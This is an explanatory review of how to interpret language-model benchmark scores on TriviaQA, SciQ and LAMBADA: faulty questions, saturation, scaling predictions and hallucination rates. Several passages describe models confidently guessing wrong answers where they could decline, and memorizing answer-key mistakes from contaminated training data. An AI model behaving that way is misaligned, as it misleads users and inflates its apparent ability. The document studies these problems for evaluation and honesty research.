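Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026), in *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, estimate that 15.9% of TriviaQA questions are underspecified, meaning that a reader can't settle on one interpretation without more context. The question in their title, which comes from Natural Questions, doesn't specify the championship, the year or what counts as rich. To get the estimate, they had a small language model, Qwen3 4B, classify 1,000 randomly chosen TriviaQA questions as clear or underspecified. Of the four tests they examined, TriviaQA had the lowest share of underspecified questions and FRAMES had the highest, at 53.4%.

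The estimate depends heavily on how well Qwen3 4B separates clear questions from ambiguous ones. It agreed with the existing labels on 71% of 855 questions, and on 77% of 150 questions that a researcher with linguistic training had checked. If it mistook clear questions for ambiguous ones as often as the reverse, it would have flagged at least 23% of TriviaQA even if every question there were clear. It flagged only 16%, so it probably behaves differently on trivia or errs mostly by missing ambiguous questions. The true share of ambiguous questions could be close to zero or well above 16%. For example, if the model wrongly flags 5% of clear questions and catches only 47% of ambiguous ones, the true share is 26%.

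One flagged question asks who wrote the piece known in much of the Western world as "The Wedding March" or "Here Comes the Bride". These are two different pieces, the first by Mendelssohn and the second by Wagner. TriviaQA accepts only Mendelssohn, so Gemini 2.5 Flash was marked wrong for answering Wagner. Qwen3 4B correctly flagged the question, but its explanation wrongly traces "Here Comes the Bride" to a 1935 film of *The Wizard of Oz*.

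A flagged question may still be answerable. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash both had F1 scores of about 76% on the flagged TriviaQA questions and significantly higher scores on the rest. Huang and colleagues then showed each model the listed answers, had it rewrite the flagged questions more clearly, and gave the new versions to the other model. GPT-4o's score rose by 7.8 points and Gemini's fell by 1.6, but with only 159 questions, neither change is conclusive. On the other three tests, rewriting raised both models' scores by 9 to 20 points. The researchers think rewriting helped less on TriviaQA because quiz questions usually contain enough information already.

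Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, repeat the 16% figure from the same research, so it isn't independent confirmation. They used the same method to label the rest of TriviaQA's Wikipedia questions, then tested whether signals from Llama 3.1 8B, such as how much its answers varied, could identify the questions labeled ambiguous. The best signal scored 0.57, where guessing scores 0.5. On AmbigQA, where people labeled the ambiguity, the best signal scored 0.73. Either many of the TriviaQA labels are wrong, or the questions labeled ambiguous seldom confuse the model.

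People may also disagree about what counts as ambiguous. Staliūnaitė and colleagues present "Marie Curie's country of birth?" as a clear TriviaQA question with the answer Poland. Warsaw belonged to the Russian Empire when Curie was born there in 1867, but few quiz players would answer "the Russian Empire".

### Faulty questions in other tests

Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, looked for errors in 15 older tests. They gave each question to several leading models and inspected by hand any that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong answer keys and removed badly written questions. In one badly written question from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a farmer has ten stalls in the first sentence and twenty in the second.

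| Subject | Tests | Questions checked | Removed | Answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | SingleOp, SingleEq, MultiArith, SVAMP, GSM8K, MMLU High School Math | 1,312 | 76 (5.8%) | 7 |
| Logic | Object Counting, Logical Deduction and Navigate, all from BIG-bench | 600 | 9 (1.5%) | 0 |
| Tables | TabFact | 200 | 27 (13.5%) | 3 |
| Reading | SQuAD 2.0, HotpotQA, DROP | 750 | 193 (25.7%) | 16 |
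| Common sense | Winograd Schema Challenge | 200 | 5 (2.5%) | 0 |
| Images | VQA v2.0 | 600 | 352 (58.7%) | not counted |

On GSM8K, SVAMP, TabFact and VQA v2.0, faulty questions outnumbered the best models' mistakes. TriviaQA, SciQ and LAMBADA were not among the 15 tests, and the rates of faulty questions vary too much between tests to carry over to them. The reading tests are the most similar to TriviaQA. Most of their faulty questions were open-ended and had more valid answers than anyone could list, which is also a problem for exact-match scoring on TriviaQA.

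Faulty questions did not explain all the mistakes, because even after the cleaning, no model had a perfect score on most of the tests. One question describes someone who stirs coffee with a pen, a bad idea because "it got full of ink". Most of the models wrongly answered that "it" was the pen. Vendrow and colleagues ran these models in January 2025, and newer ones may do better, but the example shows that when a model scores near the top of a test, its few wrong answers can't be blamed on faulty questions without checking.

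Their method finds only some of the faults. If every model gives the same wrong answer as the key, nobody inspects the question. This is most likely when the models have seen the test in training and learned its mistakes.

The same method would take little work on SciQ. Sood and Savelka fine-tuned Qwen3 8B to answer with letters, and it then got 96.9% without the passage. It missed only 31 questions, which one person could read in an afternoon. If the model matches the key on a quarter of the faulty questions by luck and hasn't memorized the answers, there are at most about 41 faulty questions (31 ÷ 0.75).

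On LAMBADA, the answer is always the word the novelist wrote, so passages with two equally good endings are a bigger concern than wrong answer keys. Two people guessed each answer correctly, but the single reader Chu and colleagues tested missed 14 out of 100. Some of those misses may be careless mistakes, and others may be reasonable words that the novelist didn't choose. To tell them apart, an auditor could ask several new readers whether the model's word fits as well as the original.

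### When a score is too high

Suppose that 40 of SciQ's 1,000 questions are faulty. If the key for each of them gives a wrong option as the answer, a model that knows all the science will score 96%. If each has two equally good options instead, the model will match the key about half the time and score about 98%. In general,

highest expected score = (1 − f) + f × g

where *f* is the share of faulty questions and *g* is the chance that a model with all the relevant knowledge matches the key on one of them.

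A score well above this limit can suggest contamination. If none of the four options is correct in any of the 40 faulty questions, *g* is 0.25 and the limit is 97%. A model that scores 99% must have matched the key on at least 30 of the 40, whereas guessing would match about 10. The most likely explanation is that the key was in its training data.

There are explanations other than memorization. The auditor may have been wrong about some of the questions, or most people may read an ambiguous question the same way its writer did. A model fine-tuned on SciQ's training questions could also have learned the habits of the crowd workers who wrote them. The strongest evidence of memorization therefore comes from questions whose answer key is plainly wrong. If a model answers similar questions correctly but repeats the key's mistakes on these, it has probably memorized them.

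*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel et al., 2026) describes a case with both problems. OpenAI found that the coding test SWE-bench Verified rejected some working solutions, and that scores increasingly depended on whether a model's training data included the relevant code.

A model could score above 84% on TriviaQA even if the 16% estimate is right, because it can still get some of the flagged questions right. If it answered every clear question correctly and 76% of the flagged ones, roughly as GPT-4o and Gemini did, it would score 0.84 + 0.16 × 0.76, or about 96%. If exact match also rejected one correct answer in ten, as string matching did in Wang and colleagues' comparison, the same model would score only about 87%.

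### The saturation index

Akhtar and colleagues call a test saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score the test seems to allow. To measure this, they take the best score on a test, s₁, and the fifth best, s₅, and calculate

SE = √((s₁ × (1 − s₁) + s₅ × (1 − s₅)) ÷ √n)

R = (s₁ − s₅) ÷ SE

saturation index = e^(−R²)

The index is close to 1 when the top five models are nearly tied and falls towards 0 as their scores spread out. A value of 0.7 or more counts as high saturation and 0.9 or more as very high. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the best model scored 99.2% and the fifth 98.2%. These scores give an SE of 3.4 points, an R of 0.30 and an index of 0.92.

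The formula for SE contains √n where an ordinary standard error has n, so 500 questions count as about 22. Akhtar and colleagues chose √n to stop a few huge tests from dominating the results. With n instead, the index for MATH-500 drops from 0.92 to 0.14, which is labelled low. When they used n for all their tests, the ranking stayed much the same (a correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of the tests kept their label. The index is therefore better for ranking tests than for deciding whether a particular one is saturated.

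The researchers applied it to 60 text-based tests, and 29 had high or very high saturation. The share of tests at those levels rose from 43% among those less than two years old to 55% among those more than five years old, though this trend was not statistically significant on its own. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because a larger n in the formula makes R larger for the same gap in scores.

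Keeping the questions secret made no clear difference to saturation, but only four of the 60 tests kept them secret. Tests with free-text answers were as saturated as multiple-choice ones. Tests written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age, while crowdsourced tests were more saturated but also older. This gives some reason to expect SciQ, a crowdsourced test from 2017, to become saturated sooner than a test written by experts.

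The 60 tests include TriviaQA and LAMBADA but not SciQ. For any of the three, a reader can calculate how close the top five models must be for the index to reach 0.7. The table compares this gap with the ordinary 95% margin for the difference between two models near the top score, calculated as if they had answered different questions. The top scores are illustrative.

| Test | Top score | Ordinary margin | Gap at which saturation becomes high |
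|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 96% | 1.7 points | 3.5 points |
| TriviaQA, Wikipedia subset | 88% | 1.0 points | 3.1 points |
| LAMBADA | 86% | 1.3 points | 3.6 points |

TriviaQA can thus count as highly saturated even when its best and fifth-best models differ by three points, which is more than five ordinary standard errors. On SciQ, once the best model reaches 96%, any other model above 92.5% is within the gap allowed for a saturated test.

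Models can have similar scores on a task without having mastered it. LiveBench, a regularly updated test, had an index of 0.99 even though its top scores were only about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation, and a better kind of model may end it.

Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, argues that some of these plateaus are permanent unless the model gets more information. If a question has two equally likely meanings, no model can reliably give the answer its writer intended. Majumdar measures the limit as the share of uncertainty about the answer that the question removes, and uses the saturation index to look for such limits. Top scores were nearly perfect on mathematics tests with high saturation, but leveled off well below that on Natural Questions and another ambiguous question-answering test. Ambiguity is a plausible cause, but so is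 strict marking, since string matching rejects many correct answers on Natural Questions.

### Which models the tests still separate

The table gives some of the highest published scores and the conditions behind them.

| Test | Model | Conditions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | Qwen3 8B (2026 test) | No passage, answers by letter | 95.2% |
| SciQ | Qwen3 8B (2026 test) | The same, after fine-tuning on SciQ | 96.9% |
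| TriviaQA | GPT-4 (2023 test) | Sample of 1,938 questions, human marking | 90.2% |
| TriviaQA | Llama 2 70B (2023 test) | Wikipedia subset, five examples, exact match | 87.6% |
| TriviaQA | GPT-4o (2024 test) | No documents, exact match | 86.4% |
| LAMBADA | GPT-3 (2020 test) | Several examples, fill-in-the-blank prompt | 86.4% |
| LAMBADA | GPT-3 (2020 test) | No examples | 76.2% |

Most of these results are old because developers of the strongest models now emphasize other tests. The leading models of late 2026 are far more capable than GPT-4 and would probably score closer to the limits.

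Of the three tests, SciQ has the least room for scores to rise. Without the passage, it still separates small models very well, as Sood and Savelka's results for Qwen3 show. It also shows progress early in training, when a model may score anywhere between 60% and 80%. Two models that score above 95% will rarely differ by enough questions to rank them, and supplying the passage brings even weaker models close to the limit.

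TriviaQA separates models over a wider range. Scores in Meta's five-example comparison spanned 26 points, and gaps of a point or two are larger than chance would explain. Near the top, much of the remaining distance to a perfect score may come from the marking. Human marking raised the scores of GPT-4 and Bing Chat by about eight points each but left them only about half a point apart, too little to rank them on 1,938 questions. Better marking therefore gives such models more accurate scores but won't necessarily separate them.

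The models that researchers usually run on LAMBADA can still score much higher. The designs compared in *Gated DeltaNet-2* all scored below 50%, far from any plausible limit, so the main obstacle to ranking them is chance variation in the scores. A model that already gets 86% right misses about 700 passages, and it is unclear how many of those have an ending that anyone could infer. Perplexity can still reveal differences between models at that level.

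### Keeping or retiring a saturated test

A test that no longer separates the best models can still be useful for small ones. The saturation index compares only the top five models, so a high value is no reason to stop using SciQ on models with a billion parameters. Old tests also let researchers compare new results with earlier ones, if the prompt and scoring method are the same.

Tests on which models score near the limit can also catch regressions, which are losses of ability after a change to a model, because the scores still have plenty of room to fall. Suppose a developer compresses a model that scores 96% on SciQ to make it cheaper to run. The compressed version misses 35 questions that the original got right and correctly answers 10 that the original missed. The score falls by 2.5 points with a standard error of about 0.7, which is a clear loss.

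Vendrow and colleagues give another reason to keep such tests. Developers usually abandon a test once models reach 90% to 95% and blame the remaining mistakes on faulty questions, so nobody finds out whether a model can do the simple task every time. They recommend cleaning the questions so that a model can score 100%, and using the test until models do. Cleaning SciQ would take little work because few of its questions remain in doubt.

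The case for retiring a test is strongest when people use its scores to compare leading models or to decide whether a problem is solved. Akhtar and Reuel (2026), in their slides for *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, warn that a saturated test with known faults creates false confidence that a question about a model's abilities is settled. Developers may also keep adjusting their models to gain the last few points, and the models can learn the answer key's mistakes as a result. A model that answers correctly where the key is wrong loses a point, so a small drop near the limit may be an improvement.

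Akhtar and colleagues recommend deciding in advance when to revise or retire a test, and reporting the spread among the top models along with the best score. It makes sense to leave these three tests out of rankings of leading models and keep them for small models and regression checks. In a regression check, the developer should read the questions whose answers changed before treating a small drop in score as a loss of knowledge.

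## Predicting larger models and other tests from a score

A developer who wants to compare 20 mixtures of training data can't afford to train a large model on each. Developers usually train small models on the mixtures instead, and use their test scores to choose the mixture for the large model. For example, the team behind the open model Olmo 3 trained many models with 30 million parameters, each on a different mixture. The team then fitted a formula for each test to predict the result of any other mixture, and used the formulas to plan a training run of about six trillion tokens (*Olmo 3*, 2025). This method works only if a test ranks the mixtures in roughly the same order for small models as for large ones.

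### Signal, noise and decision accuracy

*Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) measured how well 30 benchmarks serve this purpose, using models with 60 million to 32 billion parameters. The 30 included TriviaQA but not SciQ or LAMBADA.

For the main experiment, they used 25 sets of training data and had models of several sizes trained on each. The 25 sets form 300 pairs. For each pair, the researchers checked whether the small models came out in the same order as the models with a billion parameters:

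decision accuracy = pairs in the same order at both sizes ÷ all pairs

A decision accuracy of 80% means that a developer who uses small models to pick the better of two datasets will pick the wrong one for the large model a fifth of the time, compared with half the time if they picked at random.

Two things make a wrong choice more likely: scores that are close together and scores that fluctuate. Heineman and colleagues measure the first with the signal, which is the spread of scores among models trained with similar amounts of computation:

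signal = (highest score − lowest score) ÷ average score

They measure the second with the noise. Developers save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, and its score can go up and down between one checkpoint and the next. The noise is the size of these fluctuations near the end of training:

noise = standard deviation of the last few checkpoints' scores ÷ their average

Suppose 25 models score between 10% and 14% on a test, with an average of 12%, and a typical model's scores over its last checkpoints have a standard deviation of 0.12 points. The signal is 4 ÷ 12 = 0.33, the noise is 0.12 ÷ 12 = 0.01, and the signal-to-noise ratio is 33. If the standard deviation were 1.2 points instead, the ratio would be only 3.3, and the final ranking would depend heavily on when training stopped.

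A more direct way to measure noise is to train the same model several times with different random starts. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024) did this with seven-billion-parameter models, and recommends accepting a change in method only if the gain is larger than the variation between such runs. Few teams have the compute to do this for every experiment, so Heineman and colleagues trained 20 one-billion-parameter models to see whether checkpoints could replace the repeated runs. Tests that fluctuated more between checkpoints also varied more between random starts (R² = 0.82) and between different orders of the training data (R² = 0.86), so variation between checkpoints is a reasonable substitute.

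Across the benchmarks, the signal-to-noise ratio explained about 63% of the variation in decision accuracy, while signal or noise alone explained little. Adding questions helped up to about 1,000 and often did little after that. A random sample of 1,000 questions from ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, gave better decisions than all of MMLU, which has more than ten times as many questions as the sample. SciQ's 1,000 test questions may therefore be enough for this purpose.

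### Bits per byte on TriviaQA

Heineman and colleagues scored each benchmark in two ways. On TriviaQA, one was exact match and the other was bits per byte, which measures how surprised the model is by the correct answer:

bits per byte = −log₂ p(answer | question) ÷ number of bytes in the answer

| TriviaQA | Exact match | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio, models with 1 billion parameters | 27.9 | 61.8 |
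| Decision accuracy, from 150 million to 1 billion parameters | 68.3% | 85.3% |
| Error in predicting a model with 13 billion parameters | 2.5% | 0.5% |

The small models put about 205 of the 300 pairs in the right order with exact match and about 256 with bits per byte.

The difference arises because exact match discards most of what a small model has learned. Suppose that, when asked which river Norwich is on, one model gives the answer "Wensum" a probability of 0.001 and another gives it 0.01, but both give "Thames" a higher probability. Both models score zero on exact match. "Wensum" has six bytes, so the first model needs 9.97 ÷ 6 = 1.66 bits per byte and the second needs 6.64 ÷ 6 = 1.11. The second model is closer to knowing the answer, and a larger model trained on the same data is more likely to get it right.

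At a billion parameters, TriviaQA with exact match had the highest signal-to-noise ratio of any single test scored in the usual way, but its decision accuracy was mediocre. ARC Easy had a lower ratio (21.0) and a decision accuracy of 93%. This is probably because the decisions start from models with 150 million parameters, which can answer so few trivia questions that their exact-match scores are all close to zero. A test that is excellent for comparing models of one size can therefore be poor for comparing smaller ones.

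Bits per byte has the largest advantage on tasks that small models can't do at all. On MATH, a set of competition problems, it raised decision accuracy from 51%, about chance, to 90%. Across all benchmarks, it improved decision accuracy in 90% of cases and predictions of the larger model's performance in 73%.

The gain varies between tests. On Jeopardy, which uses questions from the American quiz show and closely resembles TriviaQA, bits per byte raised decision accuracy only from 82% to 83%, and the error in predicting the larger model grew from 3.5% to 18.6%. Even for TriviaQA, the prediction result is less certain than it looks, because another set of results in the same paper gives errors of 2.9% for exact match and 2.3% for bits per byte. The improvement in decision accuracy is more secure, since it appears again when the small models have only 60 million parameters, rising from 69.1%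 to 83.6%.

Heineman and colleagues define decision accuracy using the same measure for the small and large models. The 85.3% therefore means that bits per byte in small models predicted how the large models ranked on bits per byte, not on exact match. The two rankings should be similar, but a developer who cares about the number of correct answers needs to check that. Bits per byte also depends on the wording of the reference answer. A model that is more likely to write "River Wensum" gets a worse result if the reference answer is "Wensum", even though exact match with aliases might accept both.

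Averaging a model's scores over its last few checkpoints, instead of using only the final one, also improves predictions and takes less compute. With scores measured in bits per byte, averaging five checkpoints at both model sizes raised the decision accuracy of the 30-test average from 68.9% to 71.3%. The gain on TriviaQA was only about one percentage point because its scores already had little noise.

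For larger models, exact match on TriviaQA works well. Heineman and colleagues compared open models trained with about as much computation as each member of the OLMo 2 family. TriviaQA's signal-to-noise ratio was 28 at 1.5 billion parameters, 47 at 7 billion, 60 at 13 billion and 27 at 32 billion. No other single test had a higher ratio at the three larger sizes. The ratio fell at 32 billion because the models' scores moved closer together, which cut the signal by more than half, while the noise stayed about the same.

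### Predicting the scores of larger models

A developer may want to know how high a larger model will score, not just which dataset is better. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, predicted scores on 12 benchmarks, including all three tests. They trained models with up to 17 billion parameters on up to 350 billion tokens, and described accuracy with a simple formula:

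−log Q = A ÷ C^α

Q is the accuracy, C is the amount of computation used in training, and A and α are numbers fitted separately for each test. Suppose α is 0.2 and a model scores 50% on LAMBADA, so −log Q is 0.69 (using the natural logarithm). Ten times as much computation divides 0.69 by 10^0.2, or 1.58, which gives 0.44 and an accuracy of 65%. Another factor of ten gives 76%, so each step adds less than the last.

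On multiple-choice tests such as SciQ, even a model that knows nothing gets some answers right. For these, Krajewski and colleagues first rescale the accuracy so that guessing counts as zero:

Q′ = (Q − accuracy from guessing) ÷ (1 − accuracy from guessing)

They fitted the formula to smaller training runs and used it to predict runs with up to 6.7 times as much computation. They did the same with a more flexible curve that can bend at a certain point. The table shows the average error in percentage points. The last column shows the larger models' approximate scores, calculated by dividing each average error by its relative error.

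| Test | Error of the simple formula | Error of the flexible curve | Approximate score of the larger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 92–93% |
| LAMBADA | 2.6 | 0.4 | 74–75% |
| TriviaQA | 2.6 | 4.2 | 42% |

Measured in points, SciQ seems the most predictable of the three tests, but its scores had little room to vary. Relative to the share of questions the larger models missed, the simple formula predicted TriviaQA better than SciQ. The models missed about 7% of the questions on SciQ, so an error of half a point is about 7% of what they got wrong. They missed 58% on TriviaQA, and an error of 2.6 points is less than 5% of that. The choice of curve mattered most on LAMBADA, and nobody can know in advance which curve will fit better. A cautious developer would use both and treat the gap between their predictions as the minimum uncertainty.

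Errors of this size are small enough for planning but too large for choosing between similar methods. The three training methods that Zhang and colleagues compared differed by one point on SciQ, and an error of half a point in each prediction could reverse their order. Training small models with each method and comparing them directly is a safer way to choose.

The formula also assumes that enough computation would bring a model to 100%, which faulty questions may prevent. Krajewski and colleagues provide a version with a limit below 100%, but using it requires estimating that limit. Predictions also become unreliable when the small models score barely above chance, so the researchers left out runs that scored less than five points above it.

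Many small models now train on far more text than the Chinchilla ratio suggests, and for these the researchers split computation into the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

−log Q = A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

If the first term is much larger than the second, more training data will barely help and the developer needs a larger model. This version predicted held-out runs with an average error of 1.8 points across the tests. Those runs used either the most computation or the most text per parameter.

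Heineman and colleagues predicted accuracy in two stages. They first predicted how much probability the larger model would assign to the correct answers, then used that to predict its accuracy. Krajewski and colleagues found that two-stage methods had average relative errors of 6.4% to 6.7%, compared with 2.0% for the simple formula, because errors in the first stage carry over into the second. All these results come from base models of one standard design. The formulas need to be refitted for a different training mixture, and training a model to follow instructions can change its scores in ways that they don't cover.

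No comparable study reports decision accuracy for LAMBADA, but an experiment on choosing training data comes close. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) used small models to estimate which training texts would help with LAMBADA and with SQuAD, then trained a model of 760 million parameters on the selected texts. This model did much better than one trained on randomly selected texts, even when the small model had only 125 million parameters. The benefit started to shrink when the small model's computation fell to a quarter of the large one's, which corresponds to about half the parameters because the amount of text grew in proportion to model size. LAMBADA results therefore carry over between sizes well enough to be useful, though the experiment covers only a sixfold range in size.

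Guo and colleagues relied on the same kind of transfer when they warmed up models with artificial sequences. They used models of 160 million parameters to choose the length of the warm-up and the source of the sequences, then confirmed that the warm-up still helped at a billion parameters. They mainly measured loss on held-out web text, which, like bits per byte, changes gradually as a model improves.

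### Whether one test predicts another

Whether a model that scores well on SciQ will also do well on another test depends partly on the other test. *Olmo 3* collected 23,000 scores from 70 open models and grouped tests that ranked the models in a similar order. SciQ was grouped with other multiple-choice science and medical tests, and LAMBADA with tests in which the model mostly writes a short answer, such as Jeopardy and Natural Questions. But the researchers moved some tests by hand so that each group had a single format, so the groups don't prove that the tests in them measure the same ability.

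The report also lists scores for 24 base models. Twelve of them have between seven and nine billion parameters, so differences in size explain little of the variation among those 12. The table gives correlations between their scores. A correlation of 1 means that one score rises in exact proportion to the other, and 0 means that there is no such relationship. The last column leaves out Gaperon 8B because it had the lowest scores on all five tests, which can make unrelated tests look related. MMLU STEM is the science, technology and mathematics part of MMLU.

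| Pair of tests | All 12 models | Without Gaperon 8B |
|---|---|---|
| SciQ and MMLU STEM | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| SciQ and Jeopardy with answer options | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| LAMBADA and Jeopardy with written answers | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| Jeopardy with answer options and Jeopardy with written answers | 0.63 | 0.28 |
| SciQ and LAMBADA | 0.25 | −0.11 |
| SciQ and Jeopardy with written answers | 0.22 | −0.35 |

SciQ scores predict MMLU STEM scores well but barely predict LAMBADA scores. The Jeopardy results suggest that the form of the answer matters as much as the subject. Scores on Jeopardy questions with answer options followed SciQ scores more closely than they followed scores on the same questions without options. For example, Qwen3 8B beat Marin 8B by 19 points on MMLU STEM, three on SciQ and 1.5 on Jeopardy with options, but Marin won by almost eight points when the models had to write the answers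 to the Jeopardy questions.

With only 12 models, these numbers are rough. A correlation of 0.25 could easily reflect a true value from −0.4 to 0.7. Some of the models also come from the same developer, so they are not fully independent.

Even a correlation of 0.93 is of limited use for comparing two similar models. Among these 12 models, each extra point on SciQ went with about four extra points on MMLU STEM. Because SciQ has a limited number of questions, a score near 93% has a standard error of 0.8 points, which alone corresponds to about three points on MMLU STEM.

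### What a general factor would show

Correlations look much stronger when the models differ more. Across all 24 models in *Olmo 3*, which have between 7 and 70 billion parameters, SciQ and LAMBADA scores have a correlation of 0.78. Without the two Gaperon models, the correlation is 0.46.

Such correlations suggest a general factor, a single quantity that raises a model's scores on every test. We should expect some general factor, because larger models trained on more and better text tend to be better at almost everything. But the tests could still measure different abilities. Height and vocabulary, for example, are strongly correlated among children because both increase with age.

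There is a simple way to test whether one factor is enough. If it were the only thing that two tests had in common, their correlation would be the product of how strongly each depends on it. For any four tests, this would make certain products of correlations equal. For example, writing r for a correlation,

r(SciQ, MMLU STEM) × r(LAMBADA, Jeopardy) = r(SciQ, LAMBADA) × r(MMLU STEM, Jeopardy)

For the 12 models of similar size, with written answers on Jeopardy, the left side is 0.93 × 0.77 = 0.72 and the right side is 0.25 × 0.07 = 0.02. For all 24 models, the values are 0.78 and 0.42. One factor therefore doesn't fully explain the scores in either group, though it explains more when the models vary widely in size. At least one other influence makes SciQ and MMLU STEM scores rise together without a matching rise in LAMBADA and Jeopardy scores. It may be knowledge of science, skill at choosing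 among answer options, or training data that resemble exam questions.

A general factor also can't predict the effect of a single change to a model, because the correlation between scores came from models that differed in many ways at once. Adding many science quizzes to the training data, for example, may raise SciQ scores and leave other scores unchanged. For this reason, the Olmo team set aside four tests during development to check whether scores were rising only on the tests it was watching.

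### From trivia to harder questions

TriviaQA's facts are mostly well known, so a high score may not carry over to harder factual questions. AA-Omniscience, a newer test from the company Artificial Analysis, has 6,000 questions from academic and industry sources, covering 42 topics in six fields, chosen for their economic relevance (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). In Artificial Analysis's September 2026 snapshot of the results, the most accurate model was Claude Fable 5.1, with 67%. GPT-4 had already got 90% on a sample of TriviaQA in 2023, with people marking its answers. A model that gets nearly everything right on TriviaQA can still lack a great deal of specialist knowledge.

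The newer test also distinguishes a wrong answer from no answer. Artificial Analysis (2025) reports three numbers:

accuracy = correct answers ÷ all questions

hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + questions declined)

index = 100 × (correct answers − wrong answers) ÷ all questions

The hallucination rate is how often a model guesses when it can't give the correct answer. In late 2026 it was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and only 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, both leading models. Yet Astra has excellent factual knowledge, ranking second in accuracy behind Claude Fable 5.2 in Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) names fewer hallucinations as one of two main reasons for that model's progress.

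Accuracy alone does not show this difference. Two models could both answer 60% of the questions correctly, one with Astra's hallucination rate and the other with Argon's.

| | Guesses on 59% | Guesses on 4% |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| Wrong | 23.6% | 1.6% |
| Declined | 16.4% | 38.4% |
| Index | 36 | 58 |
| Share of given answers that are wrong | 28% | 3% |

These two models score the same under TriviaQA's usual rule, but the first would give users a wrong answer more than a quarter of the time and the second would do so very rarely.

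The two scoring rules also reward different behavior. TriviaQA deducts nothing for a wrong answer, so a model should always guess. On the AA-Omniscience index, a guess with probability *p* of being right gains *p* and loses 1 − *p* on average, so guessing raises the expected score only if *p* is above one half. A model trained to decline when unsure may lose points on TriviaQA as it becomes more reliable, because some of the guesses it no longer makes would have been right.

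Accuracy and guessing can also change separately, so a developer who tracks only accuracy can miss an improvement. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the hallucination rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy.

The hallucination rate is just as misleading on its own. In the September snapshot, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate, 1%. A model that can answer few questions can still reach such a rate by declining nearly all the others. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 67%, and an index of 43. If the index still follows the formula above, the model answered about 24% of the questions wrongly and declined only 9%, which gives a hallucination rate of about 73%.

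SimpleQA, a slightly older test, also separates wrong answers from declined questions. It has 4,326 questions written by people on ten topics (Mosolova and Seddah, 2026, *When Trivia Is Not Trivial*). To find out how well TriviaQA predicts either test, a tester would have to run the same models on TriviaQA and on that test, with the same permission to decline. The usual few-shot prompt for TriviaQA shows only questions with answers, which encourages a model to guess every time. A tester can add examples in which the reply is "I don't know" and count wrong and declined answers separately, but the accuracy is then no longer comparable with published TriviaQA scores.

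### Other languages and everyday knowledge

All three tests are in English, and a model that knows a fact in English may fail to recall it in another language. Mosolova and Seddah tested this with 3,300 quiz questions in six languages. The questions are the same in each language, so a difference in score can't be due to harder facts, although translation quality may affect it. They ran 30 open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and scored the four answer options by probability.

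| Language | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| English | 51% |
| French | 51% |
| Italian | 47% |
| German | 46% |
| Spanish | 46% |
| Dutch | 45% |

Some models had larger gaps between languages than the averages suggest. OLMo 3.1 32B, which was trained mainly on English, scored 45% in English and 33% in Spanish, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Llama 3.1 8B scored about seven points lower outside English, even though it supports several other languages. Minerva 7B, an Italian model, scored about the same in Italian and English (44% and 45%) but only 37% in Spanish and 34% in German and Dutch.

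A larger model doesn't necessarily do better. Salamandra 7B, a European model trained on many languages, scored 59% in English, while Qwen 3.5 27B scored 50%. Part of this gap may come from the scoring method. Mosolova and Seddah ran the main tests without the chat format that many of the models learned in training, and option scoring can underestimate models trained to answer with a letter. The comparison between languages is more reliable because the method was the same for each model in every language.

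The second finding is that accuracy depended on the kind of fact. On a larger set of 8,640 questions in French, covering 288 topics, the models did well on history, geography and mathematics, and much worse on celebrities, music, films and news. They also did better on older periods than on recent ones. All 30 models picked the correct diameter for the golden sphere in Auroville, an experimental town in India. Only four correctly picked what is on the pin that Katniss, the heroine of *The Hunger Games*, receives from a merchant. Random guessing among four options would have produced seven or eight correct answers, so most of the models probably chose the same plausible wrong answer.

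People and models also found different questions hard. Each topic has questions at three levels of difficulty, and in a small comparison, people's scores fell gradually from the easiest level to the hardest. A model that did badly on a topic did about equally badly at all three levels. If a person can answer an expert question about a singer, they can usually answer the beginner's questions too, but it is risky to assume this of a model.

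Mosolova and Seddah did not run TriviaQA on these models, so their study doesn't show how closely the scores are related, but it gives reasons to expect a weak link for some uses. TriviaQA has no detailed topic labels, so a weakness in popular culture may not show in the overall score. Its questions date from 2017 or earlier, so it can't test knowledge of anything more recent. Someone choosing a model to answer questions about current films in Dutch would learn more from a few hundred such questions than from a TriviaQA score.

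## Using the questions in research on honesty and oversight

TriviaQA's usual marking rule gives a model no credit for admitting it doesn't know, and leading models differ widely in how often they guess. Researchers who study honesty try to detect these guesses by looking for signs that an answer is wrong, either in what the model writes or in its internal workings. They then use the answer key to check how well those signs predict errors.

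TriviaQA suits this research because software can mark its short answers and because most models get many of its questions right and many wrong. A detector needs examples of both. A model that gets 70% of 2,000 TriviaQA questions right supplies 600 wrong answers, while a model that gets 97% of 1,000 SciQ questions right supplies only 30.

Glazer, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs*, asked two models 500 TriviaQA questions and sorted the answers into right and wrong. They averaged each group's activations, the numbers a model computes in its layers as it processes text, and took the difference between the two averages as a "hallucination direction". This direction was close to one they had found for creative writing, and pushing the models towards creativity made their TriviaQA answers less accurate. The researchers accept that their definition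 of hallucination, a wrong short answer, is narrow, but they chose it because it is easy to measure.

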